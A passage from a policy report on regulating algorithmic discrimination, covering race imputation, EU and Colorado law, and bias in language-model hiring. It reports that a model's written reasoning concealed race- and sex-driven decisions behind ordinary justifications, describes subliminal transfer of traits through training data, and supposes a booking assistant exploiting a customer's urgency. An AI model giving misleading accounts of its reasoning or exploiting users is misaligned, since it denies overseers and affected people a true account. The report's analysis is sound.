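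Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that BISG greatly understated a racial gap in real loan approvals. They used profile photographs to classify about 12,000 small business loan applicants by race, and found that lenders approved non-Black applicants 2.3 percentage points more often than Black applicants. With BISG, the gap appeared to be only 1.3 points.

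Estimating race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of their age and sex in their postcode. When they used recorded race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mislabelling alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with estimated race it was $3.42. The race estimates and the premiums both depend partly on address, so the method tends to label people Black in places where insurance is expensive. Allowing for age, sex and local economic conditions did not remove the exaggeration.

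The direction of the error therefore depends on how the mistakes relate to the outcome. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, notes that BISG often labels minority residents of affluent areas as white. If those people are more likely to get loans, the remaining group labelled Black looks worse off than Black applicants really are. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that the main problem is bias rather than random noise, so a larger sample doesn't help.

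Better methods exist. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) reports that, for people whose surnames are missing from the standard list, models using full names reduce errors at every level of neighbourhood income. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) corrects the estimated disparity itself, which reduced the error by up to 84% in a test on party registration. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers reacted to applicants' surnames.

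Asking people their race would be more accurate than estimating it with BISG. But interviewees told Black and colleagues that lenders generally avoid collecting self-reported race even when they are allowed to, and the researchers think regulators' acceptance of BISG encourages this. BISG also doesn't estimate disability or most other protected characteristics.

A trusted third party could hold the data instead. In a design by Zhang and colleagues, the insurer sends customers' permitted features and claims to an organisation that holds a deliberately scrambled record of their group. Suppose two groups are the same size and their claims average 100 and 200 per customer. If a random 20% of the records show the wrong group, the recorded averages will be 120 and 180. Because the organisation knows the error rate, it can recover the true averages and calculate discrimination-free prices without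 the insurer seeing anyone's group. BISG's mistakes are harder to undo because they aren't random.

### Europe's exception for bias testing

The GDPR generally bans processing special category data, which makes it hard for a European firm to test its model by ethnicity, religion or disability. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained an exception for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring and hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026).

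The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the conditions. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, not share the data with anyone else, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data.

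The article also covers firms that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. In January 2026, before lawmakers agreed to this extension, Europe's data protection authorities asked them to limit its scope clearly and keep strong safeguards, according to National Law Review.

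The exception removes a legal obstacle, but it does not impose a general duty on firms to test for bias or give them the data to do so. An insurer that has never recorded ethnicity must still ask its customers or estimate it, and the ban on sharing could make it hard to use a third party. If the insurer deletes the data after correcting a model, it may need to collect them again to test the next version. The same amendments postponed the Act's main duties for systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

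### How firms can pass without improving

A firm that chooses its own measure can choose one it passes. For example, the lender in the first table could report calibration and profit but leave out approval and error rates.

It can also choose whom to count. The adverse impact ratio in that table is 50%. If the lender adds an eligibility check to its website, and everyone with a high-risk rating gives up before formally applying, it will approve everyone who does apply. The ratio will then be 100%, although the same 120 people get loans. If race is imputed, the tester must also decide how to use the estimates. Assigning people a race only when its estimated probability is above a threshold can overstate or understate a disparity, depending on the threshold, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). Weighting people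 by their probabilities instead tends to understate the disparity.

The search for a less discriminatory alternative gives firms similar leeway. Some lenders accept no loss of performance, which lets them reject almost any alternative. An engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of searching, which would satisfy the regulator but might not find a better model.

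Imputation gives lenders a less obvious way to look compliant. If a regulator measures approvals by estimated race, a lender improves its figures by approving a white applicant whom the algorithm labels Black, but not by approving a Black applicant whom it labels white. Greenwald and colleagues found that the gap they measured was consistent with lenders responding to this incentive, and that banks and other conventional lenders tended to look more compliant than they were. But labelling errors would shrink a measured gap even if lenders ignored the incentive, so the evidence does not prove that lenders respond to it.

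A test may also examine something other than the decisions people receive. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish checks before a model is trained, between training and use, and after the firm starts using it. A check before use can prevent harm, but the firm may later change the cut-off, attract different applicants or let staff override the model. A check on real decisions would detect these changes, but only after people have been refused. A regulator that relies on tests therefore has to set the measure, population and thresholds in advance, and repeat the test once the model is in use.

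### Do outcome rules require decisions by race?

Critics argue that outcome rules push firms to do what input rules forbid. With the model in the first table, the lender could approve 60% of each group only by refusing some low-risk members of group A while approving high-risk members of group B, which would require looking at each applicant's group.

Defenders reply that a lender can instead choose among models trained without race, as some lenders already do, so that no applicant's race affects the decision on their application. An engineer at one firm told Black and colleagues that the firm's lawyers had accepted this approach because it kept race at "arm's length".

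This difference is real, but a long search can blur it. If a firm uses each model's racial results to decide what to try next, and repeats this thousands of times, the process begins to resemble training on race. Another engineer's firm had used adversarial networks, in which one network typically learns to make predictions that a second network can't use to infer the applicant's group. With this method, group data help shape the model itself.

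The objection is strongest against requiring equal approval rates regardless of repayment, but it can also apply to measures based on accuracy. In the audit of the online lender, for example, the researchers corrected their model's errors for Black borrowers and women by giving it estimates of race and sex.

### Letting the model see everything

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) proposes regulating what firms do with predictions and leaving the inputs unrestricted. It starts with a decision-maker who shares society's goals, such as a lender that wants to make more loans to a disadvantaged group. Withholding data would only make the lender's estimates worse. The lender does better to predict risk from all its data, including group membership, and then accept a somewhat higher risk from the disadvantaged group. Its concern for equality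 changes the cut-off for approving loans but not how it trains the model. This holds even if the data are biased, as long as they contain some useful information.

They then consider private firms, some of which want to discriminate. When people make the decisions, a regulator can't easily tell which facts about an applicant are relevant. Allowing more facts improves predictions but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen out a group. The best policy in this case, like existing law, limits inputs and tests for disparate impact, but some discrimination remains.

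Algorithms change the result if firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then see which facts predict the outcome and check that firms' decisions follow from the predictions. In the model, the regulator can safely allow every predictive input, and discrimination falls to zero.

This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must agree on the outcome to predict, which was not the case for the health algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of sickness. For the result about private firms, Rambachan and colleagues also assume that the regulator wants only to stop discrimination, not to narrow gaps further, and that groups have the same average outcome once other characteristics are known. Under that last assumption, race and sex add nothing to a model that has all the other characteristics, so the result does not cover cases like the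 online lender, where the blind model misjudged some groups.

The argument for giving a model the protected attribute comes from the part about the public-spirited decision-maker. A lender that followed that argument by setting different cut-offs by race would commit disparate treatment under US law.

Full disclosure is also rare. Guidehouse, for example, checked Meta's results without access to Meta's internal data. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) suggests that a regulator may not need a complete view if it investigates the specific problem it is worried about, such as racial disparities. When the paper applied this idea to consumer lending, both the lender and the regulator did better with complex models checked by explanation tools designed for that problem than with simple, fully transparent models.

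## How does each kind of rule apply to language models?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, and can then answer questions about documents it has never seen. Suppose an employer gets 500 applications for an office job and asks a language model whom to interview. The employer gives it each applicant's CV and covering letter, and it replies yes or no.

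The lenders and insurers in earlier sections chose which features their models received, so an inspector could read the list and confirm that race was not on it. There is no such list for a language model that reads covering letters, because it can react to a school, a hobby, a turn of phrase or a spelling mistake without the employer having chosen any of these as inputs. An input rule can still stop the employer from asking about race, but no rule can name everything in 500 letters that might reveal it.

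A language model also brings associations from its training. A credit model learns from a lender's past borrowers, so guessing race improves its predictions only if race helps predict default among them. A language model learns from millions of people's writing, which includes their prejudices, so it can mark an applicant down for a trait that has nothing to do with the job. Earlier sections described cases where a blind model is safe because group membership adds nothing to an accurate prediction. Those cases are less reassuring here because the employer never trained the model on how its own staff performed.

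### Guessing traits from text

An applicant who mentions taking her GCSEs in 2004 reveals that she is in her late thirties and went to school in England, Wales or Northern Ireland. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models make inferences like this, using comments from 520 Reddit profiles. People had read the profiles and recorded each writer's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income.

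The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time across all these traits, and that human readers can do the same, only more slowly. Speed matters because no recruiter would study 500 letters for clues to each writer's birthplace. The 84.6% figure applies to profiles in which a careful reader could find the answers, so it does not show how well GPT-4 would do with a single dry letter.

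Current models can sometimes go further and name the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one anonymous text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A model that recognises a writer may also know anything they have made public, including their age, religion or politics.

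A model can name the author of a text only if it has probably seen that person's writing in training. Another Claude model named the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. A model would therefore have difficulty naming most applicants for an office job from a letter, although it may still guess their age or sex.

Models also guess wrongly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that they misjudged an author's age and that their stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The paper cites research by Berman and colleagues, who found that eleven models' accuracy at attributing quotations varied widely with the speaker's race and gender. A wrong guess can still lose someone a job, for example if a model takes a 45-year-old applicant for a 62-year-old and denies her an interview because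 it predicts she will soon retire.

Most research on inferring traits uses social media posts. *SPARC* (2026) notes that the main datasets leave out transcribed speech, which is what a model would receive from a recorded job interview.

### Judgments triggered by dialect

A model can treat people differently by race without explicitly guessing their race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed this with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of short texts, many with the same meaning. One text in a pair might begin "I be so happy when I wake up", and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". They then asked the models what the writer of each text was like, without ever mentioning race.

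The models associated the dialect with words such as "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues compared these associations with surveys of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans from 1933 to 2012, and found that they were closest to those of 1933 but even more negative. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, however, GPT-4 chose words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious".

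In hypothetical decisions, the models also gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. A general bias against non-standard grammar did not adequately explain the results. Training on human feedback, in which developers reward the answers that people rate higher, had improved what the models said openly about African Americans but had not removed the reaction to the dialect.

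Newer models show the same effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated writers of African American English as less professional in tone, less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 of the models.

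A developer that tested only direct questions about race would have missed all this. An input rule that removed every mention of race from the letters would have changed nothing, because they contained none.

### Testing decisions on loans and jobs

Researchers can test a language model much as Agan and Starr tested employers, by sending it applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race or sex. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants, and charging Black applicants higher interest rates. The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions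 eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that the simple remedy this result suggests can fail in hiring. They took about 110 real CVs from IT workers and changed the names to indicate a Black or white man or woman. They then asked a model whether to interview each applicant. Every test included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

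When Karvonen and Marks gave the four open models a basic description of the task, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

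Small changes had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before they answered, but it came back when the employer also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed those phrases. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

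The results for names and for dialect point in opposite directions, so the two effects could cancel out under an outcome rule that compares whole racial groups. Suppose a model interviews 30% of white applicants, 36% of Black applicants who write in standard English, and 18% of Black applicants who write in African American English. If one third of the Black applicants write in African American English, the model interviews 30% of Black applicants overall. The adverse impact ratio is then 100%, even though the model treats some applicants better and others worse because of signs of their race. No study has shown this pattern in one real hiring system, but a regulator who looked only at the ratio could not detect it.

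### Redacting the text

An employer can limit what a language model conditions on by removing information from the application before the model reads it. Redaction is the closest equivalent to leaving race off a list of features. It works with any model, and an inspector can check it by reading the redacted text.

Redaction removes direct statements well but leaves many clues. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of one of four colleges. Howard and Morehouse have mostly Black students, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly white students. They chose colleges of roughly similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, much as they had favoured applicants with distinctively Black names.

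The employer could also delete the college, but employers often have a legitimate interest in where someone studied, and the applicant's clubs, volunteering and home town would remain. Staab and colleagues found that the text anonymisation methods common in 2023 did not effectively prevent language models from inferring personal details about writers.

A second model could instead rewrite each letter in neutral standard English, which would probably remove most signs of dialect. But this would also remove evidence of how well the applicant writes, which matters for many office jobs, and the second model might introduce its own biases. Rewriting does not reliably hide a well-known writer either. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting only partly prevented models from identifying a text's author.

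### Telling the model to ignore a trait

Instructing a model not to use certain information, while leaving that information in place, is much like a ban on use. An instruction costs almost nothing, and an employer can add one to a commercial model without technical help.

Nobody can confirm that a language model has followed an instruction to ignore a piece of information. In a conventional credit model, a ban on using the information means deleting a column of data, but a language model has no column to delete and processes the instruction as more text along with the application. In the hiring tests, instructions that worked with a bare description of the task failed once the employer's details were included.

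Mentioning a trait might also draw the model's attention to it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that telling models which dialect a text was in increased their bias against writers of African American English, for every model and every personal quality tested. Labelling a dialect is different from telling a model to disregard it, so an employer would have to test whether such an instruction reduces bias or increases it.

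### Editing the model's internal representation

The third method changes the model's calculations. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model is representing the concept. Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce the influence of race and sex:

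1. They ran the model on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race, and averaged the activations for Black and for white people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result, which gave a direction for race.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read a real application, they moved its activations to that midpoint and left everything else as it was.

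They did the same for sex. If v is the list of activations, u is the direction (with a length of 1) and b is the midpoint, the edit for one trait is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Suppose it averages 3 for Black people and −1 for white people, so the midpoint is 1. The edit changes every application's value to 1, so it subtracts 1.6 from an application with a value of 2.6. The discrimination-free price described earlier is similar because it calculates everyone's price with the same mix of groups.

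Karvonen and Marks tested this on the four open models, in the situations where instructions had failed. The racial gap usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias from the college line, although they had found the direction using other signs of race. This suggests the models represented a Black-sounding name and a historically Black college in partly similar ways.

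The edits lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Where a model had shown no bias before the edits, the share of applicants it accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

Internal editing has practical limits. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't reach its activations, so the developer would have to make the edit. The experiments covered only Black and white applicants and only men and women, and did not include dialect. A model may also store information about race in other directions, which the edit would not remove. The edit restricts what the model conditions on, but an inspector can't confirm that it worked by looking at the formula and has to compare the model's decisions, as an outcome rule would require.

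### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a regulator may not be able to tell from that reasoning whether race played a part. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models for any mention of race or sex in situations where the results were clearly biased. They found none, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o read the text.

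They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length. In one setting, it was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview Black applicants and women. For 63 CVs, changing only the indication of the applicant's race or sex changed the decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, and justified whichever decision it reached on ordinary grounds, such as the applicant's experience.

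A model generates its reasoning as text, just like its answer, and the reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the written steps to find the answer. A model can judge a CV without such steps, and it can always give a plausible reason for its judgment. Asking for an explanation may not correct a mistake either. The study of the six models that misjudged a writer's age describes their self-explanations as "non-corrective".

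This weakens any rule that depends on explanations. Regulation B, for example, requires American lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit. A lender that took those reasons from a language model's own explanation could tell an applicant that her debts were too high, even though the model would have approved the same application under another name.

### Testing the whole system

Outcome rules need less adaptation because they don't depend on a list of inputs. An employer can also easily test a language model by submitting the same application a hundred times with different names.

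A name-swap test shows only whether changing an applicant's name from a man's to a woman's changes the model's answer. A model could pass this test and still select 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants for interviews because it marks down career breaks. The adverse impact ratio would then be 70%, below the four-fifths threshold. Swapping names tests for something like disparate treatment, and comparing interview rates tests for disparate impact, so an employer that does only one could miss a problem.

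A developer's test of a model is also weak evidence of how the model will behave when an employer uses it, because the employer's wording can bring out a bias, as it did in the hiring experiments. The test has to use the employer's exact instructions, and the employer has to repeat it whenever those instructions change or the developer updates the model.

### Limits on training data

A rule could also try to remove prejudice by restricting what developers train on. Nobody can read all the text that goes into a large model, so developers would have to filter it automatically, and filters can miss what matters. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a strong preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second model named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before,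 although the data did not mention animals.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it mainly matters to developers who train new models on the output of related ones, a common practice. The researchers did not test racial prejudice, but their result shows that checking the content of training data cannot guarantee that a new model won't acquire a trait.

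### What AI laws do

Several recent laws apply to AI systems in general, including language models. Few of them fit neatly into one of the two approaches:

| Law | Kind of rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on deducing race, religion and similar traits from biometric data | Input rule | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU ban on predicting crime only from a person's profile or personality | Input rule | Applies since February 2025 |
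| EU ban on social scoring | Both | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Outcome rule | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU duties for AI in hiring and credit scoring | Data quality, testing and oversight | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Notice and human review | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Notice, opt-out and appeal | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
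| EU and New York rules on personalised prices | Disclosure | Apply |

### The EU's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act bans biometric categorisation that uses people's faces, voices or other biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Unlike most input rules, this ban restricts the inference rather than the data. An employer may hold an applicant's photograph but may not use AI to work out her religion from it.

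The ban covers only biometric data, so it does not stop a language model from guessing the same applicant's religion from her covering letter. The GDPR may restrict that guess, depending on how widely courts read its ban on processing special category data. A similar rule for text would directly address the inferences that Staab and colleagues tested, but it would be harder to enforce, because a language model can react to a sign of religion without writing anything about it.

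The ban on social scoring combines the two approaches. It covers systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits. Such a score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, a restriction that resembles purpose limitation. It is also illegal if it leads to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, which a regulator can judge only from the result.

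The ban on manipulation is closer to a pure outcome rule. It applies when a system uses deceptive or subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A developer can't comply just by withholding information from a chatbot.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The Act classifies AI systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Their providers will have to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. They will also have to design the systems so that people can oversee them. An exception to the usual data protection rules, described in the previous section, lets providers use sensitive data to find and correct bias.

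Regulation B, an input rule for lending, tries to keep information about race away from lenders, whereas the AI Act's data duties may require a provider to gather more data about an underrepresented group so that the system works properly for its members. The Act sets no limit on how far results may differ between groups. It is closest to a duty to test, and it leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

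The bodies writing those standards missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the updated European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025). The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for hiring and credit systems. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment is more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

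For now, a European employer that screens CVs with a language model has to follow the Act's prohibitions, the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law, but not the Act's duties for hiring systems. Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, including publishing a summary of the content they train on. Outsiders can learn something about a model's sources from this summary, but the requirement to publish it does not limit which sources developers can use.

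### Colorado replaces its AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that would have been an ambitious outcome rule. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, and to assess the impact of their systems. The law never came into effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk management programmes.

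The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its main duties begin with decisions made on or after 1 January 2027:

- A company must tell people that it uses such technology.
- If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the technology's role.
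- The person can ask to correct false personal data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable.
- Developers must give their business customers documents on the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data they trained it on.

These are mostly duties to inform people, and they do not restrict what a model may consider or limit disparities. Insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules generally comply automatically. The new law's strongest rights begin when someone receives an unfavourable decision, and in that sense PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is right to describe it as a shift towards real-world outcomes. But companies do not have to compare those decisions across groups, so complying with the law would not show whether a company rejects one group more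 often.

The law confirms that state discrimination law applies to such decisions, and that using AI is no defence. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it must divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the system. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, marketed or configured. An employer that violates a developer's terms by using a general chatbot to rank applicants may therefore bear the liability alone.

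The rights to information and correction fit language models poorly. A company must tell a rejected applicant, on request, what types of personal data the system used. For a credit model, these might be income, debts and payment history. For a language model, the answer might be just "your CV and covering letter", so she wouldn't learn what counted against her. The right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores. If the model wrongly inferred that she was 62, she may have nothing to correct, because every fact in her letter is true and the company never recorded the inference.

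A human reviewer could help, because the law requires the reviewer to examine the underlying evidence and not simply accept the system's answer. But the reviewer would see a single application, and the biases in the hiring experiments were visible only when researchers compared many applications.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. The office must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. When it held a hearing on 26 October, it had published only an interim draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least another year on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional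 violations" at first.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only where the technology substantially replaces human judgement. Companies must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A tool that only assesses whether applicants can do a job is exempt from that requirement if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Employers that want the exemption therefore have a reason to test the tool's results, which Colorado's law does not give them.

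### Personalised prices

Language models could also make it easier to charge people different prices. Suppose a customer tells an airline's booking assistant that she has to reach a funeral tomorrow. The assistant could infer from the conversation alone that she will pay almost anything, and quote her a higher fare.

The general laws on personalised pricing mainly require disclosure. Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to say so next to the price. Neither rule would stop the airline from charging the higher fare or require it to tell the customer which of her remarks raised it.

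An input rule could forbid sellers from using any personal data to set prices. That would be hard to apply to a conversation, since the assistant needs the date and destination to quote any fare, and the date alone shows that the trip is urgent. An outcome rule could require the same fare for everyone who asks for the same seat at the same time, much as Britain's insurance rule links renewal prices to new customers' prices. A regulator could check this by having several people request the same flight and give the assistant different reasons for the trip.

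Colorado's new law covers some price differences, but only in areas such as loans, housing and insurance, and only if a worse price is likely to seriously limit someone's access to them. A lender whose model sets a much higher rate for an applicant than similar borrowers get may have to explain its decision and offer a review, but the airline would not have to do either.
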